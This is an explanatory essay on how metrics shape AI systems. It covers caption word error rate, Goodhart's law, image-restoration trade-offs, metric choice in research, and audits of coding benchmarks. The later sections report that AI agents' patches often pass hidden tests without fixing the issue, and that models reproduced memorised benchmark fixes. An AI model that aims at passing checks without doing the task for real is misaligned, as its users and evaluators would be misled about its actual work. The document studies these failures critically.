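# Metrics in human-centred AI: how they shape algorithms, and how communities can choose better ones

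## What is a metric, and what is it meant to track?

In machine learning, a metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number, which people use to judge the system. The share of test questions that a program answers correctly is a metric, and so is the number of people who open an app each day. Researchers use metrics to compare methods, and companies use them to decide which version of a product to release. Engineers also build most learning systems by adjusting them until some number improves, so the choice of number affects the system itself. Researchers and designers who practise human-centred AI judge systems by what happens to people, so for them a good score matters only as far as it reflects something people need.

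### One app, several numbers

A phone app might pick up speech through the microphone and display captions, so that a deaf person can follow a conversation with hearing colleagues. Several different quantities are relevant to whether the app is good, and people often confuse them.

| Term | Meaning | In the captioning app |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The quantity a learning algorithm adjusts a model to raise or lower (a "loss" if lower is better) | How improbable the model made the words that people really spoke |
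| Evaluation metric | A number for judging the finished model | Word error rate |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks together with a metric | Recordings with correct transcripts, scored by word error rate |
| Leaderboard | A public ranking of systems by score | Speech recognisers in order of average word error rate |
| Product metric | A number describing how people use the released product | Minutes of use per week |
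| Goal | What people want from the system | The user follows the conversation |

During training, the model receives a recording and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters, often many millions of them, to lower the total loss. This works because the loss changes smoothly as the parameters change. A count of wrong words would work poorly because most small adjustments leave it unchanged.

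Once training ends, developers do count wrong words. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, give the standard formula:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker said. Every error counts equally. Their example is a twenty-word sentence about passing information to a recruiter. One caption drops the opening word and turns "the lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains". Another omits five small words, including "on", "we" and "to". Both captions contain five errors and score 0.25, but readers can learn who will get the information only from the second.

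A metric needs something to score. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) extends that definition to tests in which people interact with the system. Because the definition requires shared use, a folder of recordings on one company's server is a test set, and it becomes a benchmark when other people agree to compete on it.

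*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems. By 27 March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 systems from 26 organisations, sorted by average word error rate. The top ten on short English recordings had error rates between 5.42 and 6.05 per cent. Before scoring, the organisers remove punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um", because systems differ in whether they produce them. They also publish processing speed, and they accept that word error rate alone is not enough. But they measure speed on batches of stored recordings, so a developer could pick the top system for the captioning app and still not know whether the text would reach the user in time to answer a question.

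Product metrics are measured after release. Google's *Measuring success*, a page in a developer course, separates business metrics, such as revenue or number of users, from the metrics that describe a model. The two can move in opposite directions. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a Google engineering guide, Martin Zinkevich gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who improves a model that predicts which apps people will install. The loss falls and, in a live experiment, installs rise, but the number of daily active users drops by 5 per cent, and her team decides not to launch. Minutes of use would be just as hard to interpret in the captioning app. They might rise because the captions are helpful, or because the captions are so muddled that the user keeps scrolling back to reread them.

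### Why use a proxy at all?

Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal. A metric's validity is the degree to which it measures what people say it measures.

Proxies are common partly because the real goal is hard to measure directly at scale. To find out directly whether someone followed a conversation, a developer would have to ask or test that person after each conversation, for each version of the app, and training needs feedback on millions of examples. Zinkevich advises teams to start with behaviour that they can observe and attribute to the system, such as whether a user clicked a link, and to avoid questions like whether the user is happy. He adds that team members often cannot agree on the "true" objective, and that often there isn't one. A proxy also lets people start work before they have settled what they want.

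Some metrics look so much like the goal that people forget they are stand-ins. In *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019), the data scientist Rachel Thomas lists clicks as a stand-in for what people like, arrests for crime, and pupils' test scores for good teaching. She also describes a study that searched medical records for predictors of a later stroke and found some odd ones, including accidental injuries and colonoscopies. The records captured strokes only as billing codes for people who had reached a doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

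Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) tested how good a proxy word error rate is in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, a study at Gallaudet University in Washington. They recruited 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, who watched short clips of live television and rated the captions from 1 to 7, giving 4,832 rated viewings. Each of the 70 clips had either its original broadcast captions or captions from a speech recogniser, shown either in time with the sound or delayed.

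With the delay removed, the researchers compared each clip's word error rate with its average rating. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings fell in a perfect straight line as errors rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. They found −0.69 for the broadcast captions and −0.39 for the speech recogniser's. Squaring those figures shows that word error rate accounts for about 47 per cent of the differences in ratings between clips with broadcast captions, and about 15 per cent for automatic captions, the kind our imaginary app would show. Part of that drop may be because error rates varied less among the automatic captions, and a narrower spread tends to weaken a correlation.

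The speech recogniser's word error rate was about half that of the broadcast captions (17.2 against 33.8 per cent), yet viewers gave the two almost the same average rating, 5.20 and 5.09. When the broadcast captions appeared with their original lag, typically 7 to 12 seconds, their average rating fell from 5.09 to 3.66, although the text was nearly identical. Word error rate does not measure this delay because it only compares one text with another.

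More elaborate metrics did no better. Kafle and Huenerfauth designed an alternative to word error rate that weights each error by how hard the lost word is to guess and how far the meaning shifts. In their study, with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, it matched people's judgements better than word error rate did. When Thompson and colleagues tested its successor, the correlations were −0.63 for broadcast captions and −0.29 for automatic ones, slightly weaker than those for word error rate.

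The Gallaudet study has limits as a guide to the app. A television viewer doesn't have to reply to anyone, so a lag of eight seconds would presumably do more harm in a conversation, but the researchers did not measure that. The ratings are also proxies, because participants reported how much they had understood and the researchers did not test them on it.

### Whose goal?

"The user follows the conversation" is one goal among several, and calling AI "human-centred" means we have to ask whose goals count. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports on a conference where James Landay, vice director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, proposed analysing a system at the levels of the user, the community and society. For a self-driving car, the user is the person at the console. The community includes cyclists and pedestrians, who have to share the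 road with the car whether or not they wanted it there. At the level of society, a whole city may get heavier traffic if cheap automated driving leads people to live further from work. Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research argued at the same event that evaluators, who now mostly ask what a model can do, should ask what people can do with it.

In the captioning case, the deaf user wants to keep up with the conversation and join in. The developer presumably wants that too, but also wants subscriptions and a modest computing bill. The hearing colleague didn't install the app, but it processes their speech, and a bad caption can attribute to them something they did not say. The app could also affect people who depend on alternatives such as human captioners. Thompson and colleagues report that speech recognition has increasingly displaced human captioners on live American television, that many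 viewers have complained, and that broadcasters have defended the change by citing error rates. An employer could use the same reasoning to stop paying for human captioners, and deaf staff who had never chosen the app would lose them. All of these people are stakeholders because they use, build, pay for or are affected by the system.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Even a proxy that is good at the start may become a poor one because people rely on it. Writers on AI often cite two statements of this worry, both from the 1970s and neither about computers.

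In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. That amount can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure the central bank had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, drew the lesson in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement, which is that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

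That claim is about correlations under pressure, and it is hedged with "tend to". Goodhart later called it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, which is about the auditing of British universities. According to McIntyre (2000), she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Her version is more general than Goodhart's and omits the hedge.

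Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, arrived at a similar idea through work on evaluating government programmes. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he claimed that the more people use any quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor. He limited both claims to "the U.S. scene" and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

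One of his examples illustrates both halves. Some police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some that he had not committed.

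Campbell's officers knew how their superiors would judge them and had careers to protect. A learning algorithm has no such motive, so applying either law to machine learning requires further argument. Manheim and Garrabrant supply part of that argument. They define a Goodhart effect as any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms, some of which don't require anyone to game the metric deliberately.

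### The argument in outline

People who want communities to have a say in AI metrics often rely on a chain of reasoning that runs roughly like this:

1. Developers and researchers adopt metrics that are cheap to compute.
2. Having adopted a metric, they optimise for it.
3. Optimisation widens the gap between the metric and the goal.
4. So people with a stake in the system should help to define the metric.

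The first three steps are empirical, and evidence could show any of them to be false. The last is normative, a claim about what ought to happen.

Word error rate fits the claim that metrics are easy to compute, since anyone with a correct transcript can calculate it automatically. But regulators in Britain and Canada have adopted NER, a caption metric that requires trained evaluators to grade errors by hand. NER is by far the most laborious of the three metrics that Thompson and colleagues tested, and it tracked viewers' ratings no better than word error rate did. Metrics may tend to be easy to compute, but not all are, and the extra work does not guarantee validity.

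The claim that people optimise the metrics they adopt can mean that an algorithm lowers a loss, a researcher keeps whichever version scores best, or a manager sets a target. Kafle and Huenerfauth thought it reasonable to suppose that many speech researchers aim to lower word error rate, "implicitly, if not overtly". This inference is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Most of the disagreement concerns step 3. A widening gap between score and goal is called metric drift, and showing that a proxy is weak is not enough to demonstrate it. The Gallaudet correlations show a gap in 2026, but not whether years of optimisation made it larger. However, Zinkevich reports that early in a project all the metrics tend to rise together, including those that nobody is optimising directly, and that conflicts between them appear later, when the easy gains have gone. If that is typical, optimising a proxy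 helps for a while, and it would be useful to know how long.

Even if all three empirical steps hold, the conclusion about stakeholders needs another premise. One possible premise is about knowledge. Thomas, who later expanded her essay into a paper with David Uminsky, argues for keeping domain experts and the people most affected closely involved, and suggests that most teachers could have foreseen the effects of judging them on test scores. Another possible premise is that fairness entitles people to a say over the metrics used to judge them, whether or not those metrics drift. The knowledge premise can be tested by checking whether a community-derived metric, one whose definition experts, users or affected people settled through an agreed process, tracks the goal better than the metric it replaces. Steps 2 and 3 would still apply to such a metric once people adopt it.

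Thompson and colleagues, nearly all of whom are deaf or hard of hearing, also warn of "value capture", in which a metric becomes an end in itself and displaces the varied needs it was meant to serve. Their participants often disagreed about the same video, and ratings for many clips had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. Hard-of-hearing viewers, who more often listen while they read, penalised delayed captions more than deaf viewers did. Whoever defined a single score for caption quality would have to decide how to weigh these differing judgements.

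## How does a metric shape the algorithms that get built?

A metric affects users only if it changes the systems that people build. This can happen during training, when an algorithm adjusts a model to improve its score, or later, when developers keep the finished version that scores best or reviewers decide which research to publish. The evidence is stronger for training, where arithmetic is enough to show the effect, than for publication, where we mostly have surveys of what researchers write and arguments about why they write it.

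### Training

Suppose a photograph has a missing pixel, and everything around it suggests that its brightness was either 0 (black) or 100 (white), with equal probability. A model has to fill it in, and its loss is the squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the true value, multiplied by itself. If the model predicts p, its expected loss is

½p² + ½(100 − p)² = (p − 50)² + 2,500

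A sharp guess of 0 or 100 is right half the time and off by 100 the other half, so its expected squared error is 5,000. A prediction of 50 is always off by 50, but its expected squared error is only 2,500, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the model's prediction towards 50. In a real photograph, a model that can't tell exactly where the edge of a roof is will fill the uncertain strip with intermediate greys, which look blurred. The engineers may have wanted a sharp picture, but they chose a metric that favours this blur.

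If the loss instead counts only whether a prediction is exactly right, the best policy is to choose the most probable value. This avoids grey, but if every missing pixel has a 60 per cent chance of being black, the model will make all of them black. Blau and Michaeli (2017) demonstrated both effects in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* by adding noise to a set of images containing handwritten digits and some blank squares. The restorations with the lowest squared error were blurry. When they instead chose the most probable original, more of the restorations came out blank as the noise increased.

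Blau and Michaeli proved that a better measure of error can't solve the problem. They define "distortion" as the average difference between restored images and their originals, by any measure. "Perceptual quality" is how closely the restored images, as a group, resemble real ones. One way to define it is by how often the best possible observer can correctly tell restored images from real ones. If that observer does no better than chance, perceptual quality is perfect. A program could achieve this by ignoring the damaged photograph and returning an unrelated real one, so realism alone isn't enough either.

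The theorem applies when damage destroys information, so that nobody can recover the original with certainty. There is then a limit to how accurate and realistic an algorithm can be at once, and an algorithm at that limit can become more accurate only by becoming less realistic, and vice versa. This holds for every distortion measure, including those designed to match human vision, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what an image depicts.

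For squared error they also put a ceiling on the price. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest achievable error, and a model can get there by picking at random among the plausible originals, in proportion to their probability. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), which still uses this trade-off as its frame for judging image restoration, gives a formula from 2021 for the points in between:

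D = D\* + (P\* − P)²

Here D\* is the lowest achievable squared error. P is the distance between the model's outputs and real images, roughly how far the outputs' brightness values would have to shift to vary as real ones do. P\* is that distance for the model with the lowest error, and the formula applies when P is no larger than P\*. For the missing pixel, D\* is 2,500 and P\* is 50.

| What the model outputs | Expected squared error | Distance from real pixels |
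|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 25 or 75, at random | 3,125 | 25 |
| 0 or 100, at random | 5,000 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 5,000 | 71 |

Going halfway to realism adds 625 to the error, and going the rest of the way adds another 1,875. The sharp guess in the last row has the same error as the random one and is further from reality than the grey, because real pixels are white half the time.

The theorem describes a limit, and an algorithm far from that limit can still improve in both accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 existing algorithms that enlarge images to four times their size. On all six distortion measures they tried, no algorithm combined very low distortion with high realism, and among the best algorithms, the more accurate ones looked less real. They measured realism with an automatic score that had correlated well with human opinions in an earlier competition.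 Until 2016, they report, every algorithm of this kind had been on the accurate but unrealistic side.

Developers began to add a second term to the training loss, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, another network learns to tell the model's outputs from real images, and the model incurs a penalty when that network succeeds. The loss becomes distortion plus λ times that penalty, and a larger λ gives sharper, less accurate pictures. Someone has to choose λ, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A doctor reading a scan presumably wants a low value, since an invented detail could look like a tumour, while someone restoring a holiday photograph may prefer a high one.

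### Selection

Some metrics make poor training objectives but still affect which version of a model gets released. The developers of the captioning app would train on logarithmic loss (log loss), but they might train ten versions with different settings and release the one with the lowest word error rate.

The measure used to train a model and the metric used to choose the final version can favour different models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that sort cases into two groups, such as ill and healthy. Researchers usually train these systems on a smooth loss that accounts for how confident each prediction was. But according to the paper, they often choose the final model with a metric that depends on a fixed cut-off, such as accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right.

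Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model calls everybody healthy, and its accuracy is 95 per cent. Another finds 40 of the 50 ill patients but also raises 60 false alarms, so its accuracy is 93 per cent. A developer who selects on accuracy will keep the first model, even though it never finds an ill patient. If missing an ill patient is as bad as ten false alarms, the first model's errors add up to 500 and the second's to 160. Flores and colleagues show formally that using accuracy amounts to treating both kinds of error as equally bad, which few doctors would accept.

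Selection can also favour cosmetic changes. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined newer image metrics, in which a trained model rates a picture without seeing the original. The researchers could raise the scores by applying a standard sharpening filter or by changing how they shrank the image beforehand. Over-sharpened pictures often scored highly but looked unnatural. A team that tried many settings and kept the highest-scoring one could end up using the sharpening filter without intending to cheat.

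The winner may also just be lucky. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) analysed prediction competitions and found that in several of them, the winner's advantage was smaller than the noise in the evaluation (cited in Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, *Position*, 2024).

It is hard to say how often choosing between models by a metric changes which system people release. Flores and colleagues counted the metrics in published papers, but a developer may choose between models using one metric and report another.

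### Publication

Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and checked a handful by hand. Among the papers with two-group classifiers, 55.8 per cent used accuracy at ICML, a large general conference on machine learning, and 61.3 per cent at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 33.6 per cent used accuracy and 78.8 per cent used AUC-ROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Habits therefore differ between communities, and even researchers who study the social effects of algorithms mostly report accuracy.

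An older survey, *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020), covers more kinds of task. It analysed 32,209 results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets, taken from the public database Papers with Code in mid-2020. The database listed only one metric for 77.2 per cent of the datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, listed for 38 per cent of datasets, and it was the only one listed for 83.1 per cent of those. BLEU, the leading metric for machine translation, was the only one listed for a similar share of the datasets that used it.

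We can't read the two surveys as a trend, because one counts papers and the other counts datasets. People also entered results into the database by hand, so it may be missing some metrics that papers reported. Blagec and colleagues found 812 names in the database for just 187 metrics, including 63 for the F1 score.

Researchers' descriptions of their own work support the same conclusion. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers published at ICML and NeurIPS, another leading conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable, more than 3,500 in all.

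| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Did not mention any societal need | 68% |
| Rigorously justified a link to a societal need | 4% |
| Mentioned possible negative effects | 2% |

In the papers Birhane and colleagues reviewed, "performance" nearly always meant correctness averaged over individual predictions, all weighted equally. They point out that averaging this way is a choice, since a model can do badly for a small group and barely lower its average. They found no discussion of alternatives in the papers.

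Deciding which values a sentence expresses takes judgement, and pairs of readers reached only moderate agreement on the values in each paper. Highly cited papers are also unlikely to be typical. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covers more papers in less depth, using word-based classifiers on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Those in fields such as human-computer interaction put less weight on novelty and efficiency and more on openness. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic methods and warned that such methods favour values that are easy to spot, so the broader study is better evidence of differences between fields than of exactly how common each value is.

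Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers reject papers for low scores, though the evidence above doesn't prove it. Conferences ask reviewers to judge novelty, significance and relevance, but these are hard to assess. An improvement in performance is easy to see, so it has become, in their words, "an easily measurable stand-in" for the worth of a paper. They acknowledge having had some of their own papers rejected for uncompetitive results, and they don't count how often such rejections happen.

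Actual reviews give some indirect support. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts label 500 passages from reviews of language-processing papers for shortcuts reviewers use to dismiss work. The most frequent was demanding extra experiments without a proper reason. But a language model had already flagged these passages as suspicious, so they don't show how common the habit is among reviews in general. A demand for more experiments also isn't always a demand for a higher score.

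There is also evidence that acceptance depends on more than benchmark scores. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examines over 28,000 submissions to ICLR, a third major conference, from 2017 to 2025. Papers were more likely to be accepted, often despite reviewers' initial scepticism, when their authors replied promptly and substantively. Clearer writing and earlier submission were also associated with acceptance. These are correlations, and good papers may simply be easier to defend.

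### Why easy metrics win, and why they stay

Researchers have good reasons to prefer a metric that a computer can calculate, and Yu and colleagues, who want more human evaluation, concede most of them. Asking people to rate images is slow and expensive, and their preferences vary between individuals, cultures and occasions. An automatic metric gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing, so engineers can check every small change to a model. It also lets researchers compare a new method with one from five years ago without recruiting raters.

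These reasons explain why researchers choose automatic metrics over human judgement, but they do much less to explain why researchers choose one automatic metric over another. Blagec and colleagues describe several alternatives to accuracy, including the Matthews correlation coefficient. It uses the same four counts of right and wrong answers as accuracy and is just as fast and reproducible, and some researchers consider it more informative when one group is much larger than the other. Yet researchers rarely used any of these alternatives. Flores and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of relevant papers used log loss as a metric, although researchers commonly train on it and their software already computes it.

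Cost can't explain that. A new metric has no history, so authors have a reason to keep reporting the old one for comparison with earlier papers, but they could easily report a better one beside it. When they don't, habit is a more likely explanation, perhaps helped by accuracy being easy to understand and experts disagreeing about what should replace it.

Image restoration shows the same persistence. Its traditional metric, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is squared error on a logarithmic scale, inverted so that higher is better. Researchers widely accept that PSNR is a poor guide to how good a picture looks. Yet when Yu and colleagues listed 26 well-known restoration models from 2014 to 2025, PSNR was reported for all but one, and a study with human viewers for only five. Yu and colleagues think PSNR is often kept as a "legacy reference", but they argue that reviewers still rely on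 such scores and that researchers tune their models accordingly.

Rewards can also keep a metric in use. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers keep pursuing top benchmark scores because this brings reputation and money, even where the scores predict little about real use. If so, researchers who know that a metric is poor may still have reason to optimise it.

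Two position papers from 2026 take up this complaint, with rather different amounts of evidence. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that machine learning should put ideas ahead of scores. When a team changes several things at once and the score rises, nobody can tell which change helped, and demands for record results favour laboratories with large computing budgets. He proposes that researchers state a hypothesis, work out what pattern it predicts in a modern model, and design a small experiment to look for that pattern. He supports his argument with earlier literature and a hypothetical example, in which reviewers reject a modest study of whether language models stick more closely to a topic when the prompt is longer, because it uses older models and doesn't top a leaderboard. The example makes the complaint clear, but because it is hypothetical, it can't show how common the problem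 is.

He also considers the objection that researchers could tune a tailored experiment, even unconsciously, to confirm their preferred explanation, and that a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. He answers that explicit predictions and control tests can make such experiments just as rigorous. That seems right if researchers commit to their predictions before they see the results, but Karl and colleagues report that registering studies in advance has not caught on in machine learning.

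Yu and colleagues also scored the outputs of many restoration models on 100 images. PSNR tended to fall as the field moved from older models to GANs and then to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, even though the newer pictures looked more realistic. When they asked people to compare two models, SUPIR and HAT, people judged SUPIR at least as good in 83.5 per cent of comparisons overall. For hand-drawn pictures, however, people judged HAT at least as good 77.7 per cent of the time, so some users would also have chosen the wrong model if they had relied on average human opinion.

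Karl and colleagues' data fit poorly with their claim that metrics hold the field back, because researchers adopted GANs and diffusion models while PSNR was falling. Real-ESRGAN, one of the most popular models on their list, was published without scores for PSNR or SSIM, the other traditional metric, and had 34,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure popularity rather than picture quality, but they suggest that a restoration model can succeed without a top score on these metrics. Karl and colleagues suspect that researchers never pursue or publish many other interesting ideas because the scores would be disappointing, but a survey of published papers can't count those ideas.

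## Where have research scores come apart from their goals?

Two of the most closely watched kinds of AI score are the share of programming problems a model solves and a chatbot's rating in a public vote. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared both with something closer to the goal and found them misleading, for several reasons. A metric may measure the wrong construct, or a different quality from the one people care about. The test items may be faulty, so that good answers fail or bad ones pass. A model may have seen the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. Or a developer may try many versions and report only the best result. These problems need different remedies, since repairing a faulty test doesn't help when a metric measures the wrong quality.

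### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from an issue, a real bug report or request that a human programmer has already dealt with, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and edit files by itself, receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It must write a patch, a set of changes to that code.

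OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades an agent's patches. A program applies each patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which checks whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test, and the agent's score is the share of problems it patched correctly.

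A patch must do more than this to be accepted into an open-source project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. It paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches, which five models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

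Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To estimate how much this mattered, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The test scores needed no correction, because the human patches all pass the tests.

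After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also relies on a sample of only 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly lie between about 54 and 80 per cent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 54 per cent would leave a gap of roughly 15 points, so the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size.

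Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed a bug. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that had passed without solving the problem. By Claude 4 Opus, more of the failures were only about quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

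*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a complaint about quality. A task asks for one function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. Users see the same text either way, so a test that checks only what the program prints today can't detect the problem. But if a programmer later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of this one will go to the new place.

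The main cause here is that the tests measure the wrong construct. They check behaviour, while maintainers also consider whether they want to look after the code. Lu and colleagues, who work at Cognition, which makes a coding agent, cite METR's finding as one reason for building a new benchmark. The maintainers of 36 projects wrote its tasks and defined what "mergeable" means for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task. However, a language model applies some of their rules, so the score is still a proxy for the maintainer's own verdict.

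METR's study offers only weak evidence of metric drift. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates appeared to shrink.

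METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after comments, and better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Several stronger generations have followed it, so the finding that half of the passing patches would fail review may not apply to a late 2026 model.

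### Faulty tests and leaked answers

The tests in SWE-bench Verified can also be too strict. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. It examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

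The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue never mentioned. In one problem from the pylint project, the tests look for a function named "get_annotation". The issue doesn't contain that name, so a patch that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The issue given to the agent describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

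OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84 per cent, only slightly above the record at the time.

This seems to conflict with METR's data. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR's sample was small and came from three projects, which may explain some of the difference. A maintainer can also have other reasons to refuse a patch that failed an unfair test.

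OpenAI found contamination as well. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django, the project concerned, might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The code, fixes and release notes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

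To look for more cases of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the problem word for word. OpenAI's check didn't measure how much contamination raised any model's score. But contamination is especially worrying when tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet a requirement that an equally capable model could not infer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

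OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an individual who audited the whole set describes 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable.

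The faults do not all push scores in the same direction:

| Fault in the task | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description never gave | Too low, because correct solutions fail |
| The description leaves out something the tests require | Too low, because reasonable solutions fail |
| The description is misleading | Too low, because following it leads to failure |
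| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high, because incomplete solutions pass |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project. The task's misleading instructions asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed them would fail. The engineers found that tests that check too little were the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, but the review with AI agents found this for only 4.1 per cent.

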